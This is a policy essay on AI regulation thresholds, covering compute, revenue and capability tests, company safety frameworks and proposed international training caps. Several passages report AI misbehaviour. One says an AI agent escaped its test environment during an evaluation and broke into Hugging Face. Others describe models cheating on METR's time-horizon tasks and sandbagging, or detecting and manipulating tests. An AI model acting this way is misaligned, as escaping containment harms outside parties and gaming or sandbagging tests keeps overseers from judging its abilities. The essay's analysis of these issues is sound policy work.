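In June, six months before this disclosure, Anthropic had proposed a lower threshold for the United States. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results, report on their overall risks every six months and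 bring in an independent evaluator. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that only a small number of developers would meet both the compute and financial criteria. Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

In October Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress. A spokesperson told Reuters that it represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day with a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He conceded that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley"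 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reprints the opening of the post). He returned to the point on 30 November, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that smaller firms would struggle more with the costs than their richest competitors would. It also points out that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

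The complaint about small firms is a weak objection to the framework as published. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations is exempt unless it also has $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget, and few people would call a company with that much revenue or research spending small. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also describes the framework as applying only to the largest developers.

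Sacks's objection is strongest in the word "eventually", because the compute test will exclude fewer and fewer companies as the cost of training falls. A well-funded start-up can already afford to reach 10^25. On H100s working at 40 per cent of their full speed, it takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. As that cost falls, the money tests will almost entirely determine which companies are covered. Ordinary software companies may pass those tests too, once they have built AI into most of what they sell. Whether they would then be covered depends on how compute is counted when one company trains a model and another modifies it, which the framework leaves open. If the original compute counts, a bank's software supplier could cross 10^25 by fine-tuning somebody else's model. A rule like the European one-third would remove most of this problem.

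Anthropic's disclosure, a few days after Sacks's remarks, weakens the claim that 10^25 is a hundred times below the frontier. If Anthropic trained some of its most advanced models with less than 10^26 operations, the gap for those models is less than a factor of ten. The disclosure is also the best available argument for a threshold of 10^25, since California's threshold apparently excludes models generally considered advanced. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it proposed the lower threshold, and it alone knows the figures. But a company trying to shield its products from regulation would be unlikely to publicize that the existing rule doesn't cover them while proposing one that would.

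The two accounts of the facts in this dispute are oddly far apart. They differ by a factor of ten or more on the size of commercial products, whereas the two governments in the quarrel over Soviet tests differed by a factor of two or three on something that one of them was hiding underground. Companies could settle the current dispute by publishing a few numbers.

Advocates of stricter regulation disliked the draft for other reasons. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects their reactions. One critic he quotes says the bill would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Others thought it was weaker than those laws on internal use and on how fast companies must report incidents, and that it would make it harder for a court to block a dangerous model. If they are right, the bill would lower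 the compute threshold tenfold and cover more models, but require less of some companies that the states already regulate. In a reply printed in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He also promised to revise the part on state law. Neither he nor his critics said much about the 10^25 threshold.

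### California after the Hugging Face attack

The first serious test of SB 53 was an incident in July 2026 that the law did not cover. The California State Assembly told participants in a hearing the following month that an AI agent had escaped its testing environment during an internal safety evaluation at OpenAI, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, considered the narrower law a mistake.

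The law's high bar for what a company must report, rather than its compute threshold, seems to be why OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in under that part of the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points to this bar, which depends on results such as deaths. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody can stay below it, whatever the size of its model. OpenAI would still have had no duty to report if the legislature had set the compute threshold at 10^25 or left it out.

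In September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes, and on 18 November his office released the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts had advised on it. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it came after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests and attacked outside platforms. The main proposals are these:

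- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test models during training, development and use.
- Developers would need a proven way to shut a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident, within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

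The governor's office describes the baseline standards as binding on "all AI companies". If taken literally, the 10^26 threshold would no longer determine who has to meet them. Legislators chose a compute threshold because a state cannot send independent testers to everyone who trains a model, and that problem would return. The legislature will probably restore some cut-off when it turns the proposals into bills, which members can introduce from 7 December. The recommendation on shutdowns, as listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, already refers to "large" AI systems.

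CalMatters also lists a recommendation that developers be required to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. A company might train its next model with less than 10^26 operations while thousands of copies of the current one run experiments, write code and prepare data for it. A count of training compute would include, at most, the compute used to prepare the data. The proposed disclosure would cover the rest of this work and give the state some warning of the self-improvement it wants the power to cap. Regulators would first need a rule for counting this compute, because the same copy of a model may work on a customer's software and then on its developer's research, and the chips use the same operations for both.

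## Limits and triggers on money

Several of the AI laws that set thresholds in computing operations also set them in dollars. Money has long attracted negotiators because it covers everything a rival might buy. A navy that faces a limit on battleships can build cruisers instead, but a smaller military budget leaves a country less to spend on either. The United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977), a report by government budget experts, adds that budgets include research, so a limit could slow improvements in weapons as well as growth in their numbers. Even so, rival powers have rarely agreed to limit their spending.

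### The Soviet proposal of 1973

In *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets*, Becker (1977) counts more than 20 Soviet proposals to cut military budgets in the two decades after 1948. In 1964 a Soviet delegate called such cuts the least complicated way to slow the arms race. Each government would choose what to cut, and none would have to reveal how its defences were organised.

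In September 1973 Andrei Gromyko proposed at the United Nations that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent from that year's level and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries.

China objected that cutting military budgets by equal percentages is unfair to the weaker side. If one country spends 100 and another 10, a 10 per cent cut leaves them at 90 and 9, with the ratio unchanged. Britain objected to the secrecy of Soviet military spending. In the United Nations' *2180th Plenary Meeting* (1973), its delegate, Donald Maitland, read out the whole published Soviet defence budget, a single line that set it at 17.9 billion roubles. He asked who would take seriously "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity". Mali's delegate supported the proposal but conceded that it was hard to say where a military budget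 begins and ends, since universities and private companies do some of the research. He added that a state could cut its published budget and carry on arming as before.

Mikhail Gorbachev later showed that the suspicion was justified. In 1989 he told the Soviet parliament that the real defence budget that year was 77.3 billion roubles, not the published 20.2 billion. A government that hides three-quarters of its spending can cut its published budget by 10 per cent without spending less, by moving some of the published spending into the hidden part.

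The General Assembly adopted the Soviet proposal in December 1973, but only as a recommendation, which the other permanent members ignored. It also voted 93 to 2, with 26 abstentions, for an expert study that Mexico had suggested (United Nations, *Reduction of the military budgets of the States permanent members*, 1973). The experts reported in 1974 that any agreement would need common standards for measuring and comparing military spending, and a way to verify it. A second group proposed a definition and a standard reporting form in 1976. The Soviet Union took part in the first study but opposed later ones. Its delegate had argued in 1964 that the League of Nations spent years on such technical work while the arms race went on. That was a fair description of the League, but most of the information missing in the 1970s was about Soviet spending.

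Prices were a problem even for governments that published their accounts. A percentage cut in each country's own currency avoids the need for exchange rates, but inflation still changes what the budget buys. American consumer prices rose by about 11 per cent in 1974, so a budget 10 per cent smaller would have bought about 19 per cent less. Soviet planners set official prices and hardly changed them, so a Soviet budget cut by the same percentage would have bought only about 10 per cent less.

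A ceiling or a ratio limit would be harder still, because it requires comparing one country's total with another's. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending in roubles without finding any more weapons, mainly because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more than it thought. The economist Robertson notes that dollar estimates of China's military budget have differed by more than 200 per cent depending on the exchange rate, while misreporting and misclassification probably cause an error of about 50 per cent. Such a limit would need an exchange rate for military goods and services alone. A United Nations group built such rates between 1983 and 1985, but only for states that had agreed to take part, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1986).

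Becker's main point about verification is that satellites, which made limits on launchers possible, cannot be used to check budgets. The nearest thing to a success he mentions is a pair of small cuts that Washington and Moscow coordinated at the end of 1963, apparently for other reasons. The idea came up again in February 2025, when Donald Trump suggested that the United States, Russia and China halve their military budgets. Vladimir Putin said he was open to it. China answered that the country with the largest budget should cut first, which was close to its position in 1973.

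### NATO's spending floor

NATO's defence ministers instead set a minimum in 2006, agreeing that each member should spend at least 2 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) on defence. In 2014, when only three members met this target, NATO leaders promised to move towards it within a decade. In June 2025 they raised the target to 5 per cent by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent for defence as NATO defines it and up to 1.5 per cent for related needs such as protecting infrastructure and networks.

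A floor encourages a government to classify spending as military rather than civilian, the opposite of what a ceiling does. Britain's parliamentary defence committee found in 2016 that the government had stayed above 2 per cent partly by including items it had not counted before, such as war pensions. NATO's rules allowed this. The 1.5 per cent category is looser, and in 2025 Italian ministers suggested that a planned 13.5 billion euro bridge to Sicily might qualify. After American criticism, the government said it had no plans to use defence money for the bridge.

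The percentage also depends on the size of the economy. Greece was one of the three countries above 2 per cent in 2014, after a depression that had shrunk its output by about a quarter. If defence spending stays the same while output falls by a quarter, a share of 1.5 per cent becomes 2 per cent. Allies can tolerate such distortions because one ally's overcounting does not threaten the others.

### Cost and revenue tests in AI law

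Monetary thresholds are much easier to use inside one country, because companies keep accounts in the same currency, auditors check them, and courts can demand to see them. AI laws have therefore used sums of money as triggers and definitional cut-offs, almost always together with a compute threshold.

California's SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own chips could not have avoided the threshold by charging itself a low price. Salaries, data and failed experiments would not have counted. DeepSeek used a similar convention when it put the cost of its V3 model at $5.6 million. It multiplied 2.788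 million chip-hours by an assumed price of $2 each and left out earlier research.

Cheaper computing would have weakened this test. At a rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If the price fell below about $1.43, the run would cost less than $100 million and SB 1047 would no longer have applied to it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers, while a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger runs. The bill would also have raised its dollar threshold every year with inflation. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold.

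The bill had a second test for companies that fine-tune a covered model, set at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. That much compute costs about $42 million at the same price, so the $10 million threshold would not have excluded any company that met the compute threshold.

SB 53, the law that California passed instead, has a threshold based on the company's revenue. The original version had no monetary threshold. In July 2025 the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By September the figure was $500 million. The committee lists the increase among changes made to answer the bill's opponents, along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

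California's $500 million test covers all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, from AI or anything else. Developers below it do not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and it set the cost test for derived models at $5 million. Later amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test.

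Training cost is at least a rough proxy for what a model can do, while revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply. A company with little revenue can still build capable models. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. Under a revenue test, such a company would count as small however large its models were. Anthropic's federal framework addresses this by also covering developers with a research budget above $1 billion.

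A threshold based on past revenue also takes effect late. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down their models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that the bill counts the revenue a model has already earned, so every new model starts out exempt, even though he thinks "day one is the most dangerous day". He expects the sponsors to switch to expected revenue or the whole company's revenue.

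The FRONTIER Act, a broader federal bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would make the California and New York approach national law and permanently replace the state versions. It would also require licences, but only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. An early critic complained that the regulator could change the thresholds and use them against developers who publish their models. thezvi, who had not yet read the whole bill, answered that no law could both guarantee freedom to publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks. The critic is still right to worry about the regulator's power, because whoever can change the thresholds decides who needs a licence.

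### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose that the law cover particular companies instead of particular models. The trigger could be a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, overseeing the whole institution instead of each loan or policy.

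Much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models, such as how it protects them from theft and how it uses them internally before release. A rule that applies to companies also avoids most of the problems with counting training compute. If a developer moves its effort from pretraining to long reasoning, or distils a large model into a small one, the work still appears in its research budget. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models strengthens this argument, since a company-based rule would cover them whatever their training compute.

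The usual objection to revenue thresholds is that a small organisation can build a dangerous model. Evo 2, a biological model that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners published in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training compute, estimated from those two figures, was about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the 10^23 at which Joe Biden's revoked order required reports on such models. A threshold based on commercial revenue would probably not cover it. As a precaution, its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, but no American law required them to.

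The July version of California's SB 53 required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less wealthy developers might create catastrophic risks, but did not let him extend the law to them himself. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while the most dangerous capabilities appear first at companies that spend billions. A separate, narrower rule for biological models would cover the clearest exception, though it would bring back a threshold for models.

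### American money in Chinese AI

The United States also limits where its investors may put their money. A Treasury rule in force since 2 January 2025 forbids some investments in Chinese companies that develop AI, chips or quantum technology, and requires investors to report others. For AI, the main test is the compute that the company used to train a system:

| What the Chinese company develops | American investor |
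|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations | May not invest |
| One trained with more than 10^24, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| Any other system trained with more than 10^23 | Must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing |

Systems for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance can fall under the ban or the reporting requirement regardless of their compute. Based on compute alone, American investors could invest in a company whose largest model was DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, if they reported the deal.

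An investor negotiating to buy a stake can check a company's compute by demanding the figure as a condition of the deal, which no foreign government could do. But the rule exempts publicly traded shares, so Americans can still buy stock in Alibaba, which trains large models. The rule also has little effect on a company that already has enough money, as DeepSeek's founder said his did. The Treasury's better argument for the rule is that American investors bring management help and contacts that Chinese money cannot replace.

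The rule began with an executive order, which a president can revoke alone. Congress gave it a firmer basis in the COINS Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025). The act adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies covered. It also extends the rules beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. The new regulations will define the technologies in detail, so the compute values could change.

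None of these rules limits how much anyone may invest in AI. An American fund can put any sum into an American developer, or into a Chinese one whose models stay below the compute threshold. No international agreement caps AI investment either, and no prominent proposal seems to include such a cap. A cap would bring back the old difficulties, because China and the United States would have to agree on what counts as AI spending and open their accounts to each other. A data centre can serve ordinary customers one month and train a model the next, so its construction budget would not show how much was spent on training. A cap in dollars or yuan would also permit more training each year as chips improved.

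## Thresholds on what an AI system can do

A limit on compute or spending would miss a model that was trained with little of either but turned out to be dangerous. A capability threshold instead applies to what a model can do, such as help a beginner make a biological weapon. Better training methods do not make such a threshold obsolete, because it applies however the developer produced the ability. However, a developer can calculate training compute from a few known quantities, whereas somebody has to test for an ability, and the result depends on how they design and score the test.

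The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, also considers a third kind of threshold, on risk. A risk threshold would cap the probability of a given amount of harm, just as aviation regulators set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This would be the most direct approach, but it depends on knowing how a system fails and having the data to estimate how often. Aviation regulators have both, but nobody has comparable data for AI. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds.

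Most existing capability thresholds appear in AI companies' voluntary policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares 12 of these policies and finds that eight include conditions for halting development.

### How the companies word them

Three of the main policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In shortened form, some of their thresholds are these:

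| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattack | None | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
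| Automated AI research | Could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI use has made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates |

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each danger. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and the company must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm numerically, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The levels for weapons and cyberattack have no numbers and use words such as "meaningful", "many" and "hardened", which makes them standards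 rather than rules.

Anthropic's figure for AI research, a doubling of the rate of progress, is more exact. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and improve their methods threefold, for a combined ninefold advance. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold advance (9 × 9). OpenAI's figure is five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. On the same assumptions, that would be about 59,000-fold over a year. A company advancing at three times the old rate (729-fold) would be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. Google would have to judge whether the company had reached Google's threshold.

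Anthropic has had to clarify even its numerical threshold repeatedly. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress itself. In July it addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because overall progress has not accelerated. It concedes in the policy's list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

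OpenAI and Google use numbers in the tests they run before deciding whether a model has reached a capability level. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached the level. Google has similar "alert thresholds". Passing one starts an assessment by the company's own staff, who can conclude that the model is still below the level. Google may then move the alert threshold. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

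Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold safety buffer between the models the company tested and the level of concern. The company dropped the figure a year later. It reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that the science was not mature enough for it to determine how large a buffer should be.

### One model with three time horizons

METR's time horizon is a popular measure of ability. METR gives a model tasks, measures their length by how long a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differed in how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, and METR considered none of them robust.

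Consider a law that forbade the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. On the lowest reading, OpenAI could have released the model, and later a successor with twice its time horizon. On the middle reading, the model's time horizon was three times the limit, and on the highest it was more than eleven times the limit.

How a tester scores cheating can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person about 24 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If a cheat counts as a failure, the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, which is under the limit, so the model is legal. If a cheat counts as a success, the rate is 70 per cent. If the tester throws out the cheated runs, it is four out of seven, or 57 per cent. Both of these rates are over the limit and would make the model illegal.

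Legislators would therefore need a rule for how to count cheating, and each option has a drawback. Counting cheats as failures makes a model that cheats more look less capable, so a developer near the limit would have little reason to train the model not to cheat. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a flaw in a scoring system is an ability that a regulator might worry about. Excluding them leaves fewer results, and probably easier tasks if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

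The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest, compared with a factor of two or three in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's software development abilities double every seven months. At that rate, the gap of about 4.6 doublings represents 32 months of progress. Even if abilities doubled every four months, it would represent 18 months. A limit with that much uncertainty could take effect a generation of models too early or too late.

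### Two scores on the same test

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In September 2026 the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, at 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another set-up, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. A law with a limit of 80 per cent would have had to specify the set-up as well as the test.

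ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models from different companies, which is sensible because every model then gets the same help. A regulator worried about misuse should probably prefer the higher score, because an attacker would use whatever set-up worked best. OpenAI's framework takes this approach, calling for tests with the best available supporting software and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold after its release, when a user writes better software for it.

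A score of 99.9 per cent also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Once several models reach the top of a test, a limit based on that test's scores can no longer be used to distinguish them, and a harder test is needed. Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping fixed tests from its policy in 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

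### Who runs the test

A developer has reason to choose the test set-up that gives the highest score when it wants to advertise a model, and to argue for the one that gives the lowest if a high score would bring a ban or burdensome duties. Under the company policies, the developer also designs and runs most of the tests and interprets the results. OpenAI promises independent testing when it thinks a model warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, although a trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, Google's policy still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

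A model may also affect the result by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that can tell when it is being tested might do this without its developer's knowledge. OpenAI plans to respond by finding ways to draw out the hidden ability or, if that fails, by assuming a cautious upper bound. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on misaligned systems, because future models may be better able to detect and manipulate tests.

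Zvi Mowshowitz objects more broadly, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that OpenAI's policy covers only dangers the company has named and can measure, so a danger nobody thought of has no threshold. This is a fair criticism of any list of dangers. A compute threshold avoids the problem, but only by requiring general precautions for every large model.

Companies have responded most usefully to uncertain tests by acting before they are sure. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the automated-research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, much as it would have if the model had crossed the threshold. Like the SALT II rule for multiple warheads, this approach overcounts on purpose,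 and it places a heavy burden on the party that adopts it.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level.

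OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did instead of a complete halt. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the strictest controls, while many other tasks stayed paused until they could meet the new requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools, which it estimated added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. The break-in at Hugging Face had prompted much of this, so it is hard to say how much the threshold contributed. OpenAI had yet to revise the framework.

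On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, including long tasks unrelated to security.

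The Critical level therefore worked as a trigger, and only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI itself judged that Astra might have crossed the threshold, decided what safeguards this required and determined when they were good enough. That fits Mowshowitz's earlier complaint that the company expected ordinary layers of protection to be enough for High models and probably for Critical ones. To its credit, OpenAI announced its suspicion before it was certain and accepted real delays. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards. The post describes a safety review at each stage of development, from training to release, so the decision depends less on whether a model has reached a named level.

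### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and separate, more modest plans for itself.

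Anthropic's explanation is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses and the rest continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

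It still promises to delay in two cases, both of which concern models past the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

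Neither covers the case in which a rival is close behind and has weak protections, or protections that Anthropic cannot assess. That seems the most likely case, and it is the one in which a promise to pause would have the greatest downside. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

Such promises work only if each side can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether its conditions apply. Still, there is some evidence that acting first can influence others, since GovAI notes that company policies of this kind served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. A promise that was withdrawn before it was tested gives legislatures and competitors weaker evidence that such restraint is practical.

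The other two companies had already allowed their rivals' conduct to affect their own safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. Google can consider the protections on other companies' models when it decides whether its own are adequate. These provisions resemble the escalator clauses in the naval treaties, except that the companies need not consult anyone.

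### Thresholds for automated AI research

Automated AI research would help AI systems reach every other capability threshold sooner, so several recent proposals concentrate on it. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published one in August 2026. They propose that, if slowing AI becomes necessary, the government should specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move money and computing power from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

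This is a trigger, and its consequences are milder than those of the cap on self-improvement that California's officials have proposed. Its supporters find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but they are less sure how much faster AI would then improve, or whether the benefits of slowing it would outweigh the harm. They want preparations that would be worth making even if the danger never appears.

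According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June, would require reports on unreleased models that had shown, unprompted, that they could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The FRONTIER Act, also in Congress, would require developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the government regular summaries. Neither provision would forbid anything, and "materially" is as open to interpretation as Google's "substantially".

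A numerical threshold would be easier to enforce, but the existing ones give late warning. OpenAI describes its fivefold acceleration as a lagging indicator, which confirms a change after it has happened. If a company needed three months to establish that it was advancing at five times the 2024 rate, it would by then have made as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate would have produced. The limits on Iran's centrifuges, by contrast, were meant to leave a year for a response. OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning, but someone would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

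Any threshold on the speed of research also needs a baseline, and AI companies hold most of the information. Fist and colleagues want developers to publish how well AI automates particular research tasks and how far they have automated their own work. They would keep this voluntary and make disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and incidents. Voluntary disclosure may be too little for their plan, because if companies supply the evidence that triggers restrictions, the company that measures most carefully and reports most openly will probably be restricted first. They also say that policy should not put cautious developers at a systematic disadvantage.

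## Proposed international caps on AI training

No international agreement in force limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. The European and American thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations trigger duties but don't prohibit training. Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would forbid training anywhere with more than a stated amount of computing power. Their main aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to control it. Such drafts go back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

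*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds compute thresholds in four. The lowest are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. The bans with the highest thresholds are in *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025).

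| Proposal | Forbids training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Forbids speeds above | Licenses or monitors speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | No limit | 16 H100 chips, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No threshold | No limit | No threshold |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
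| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

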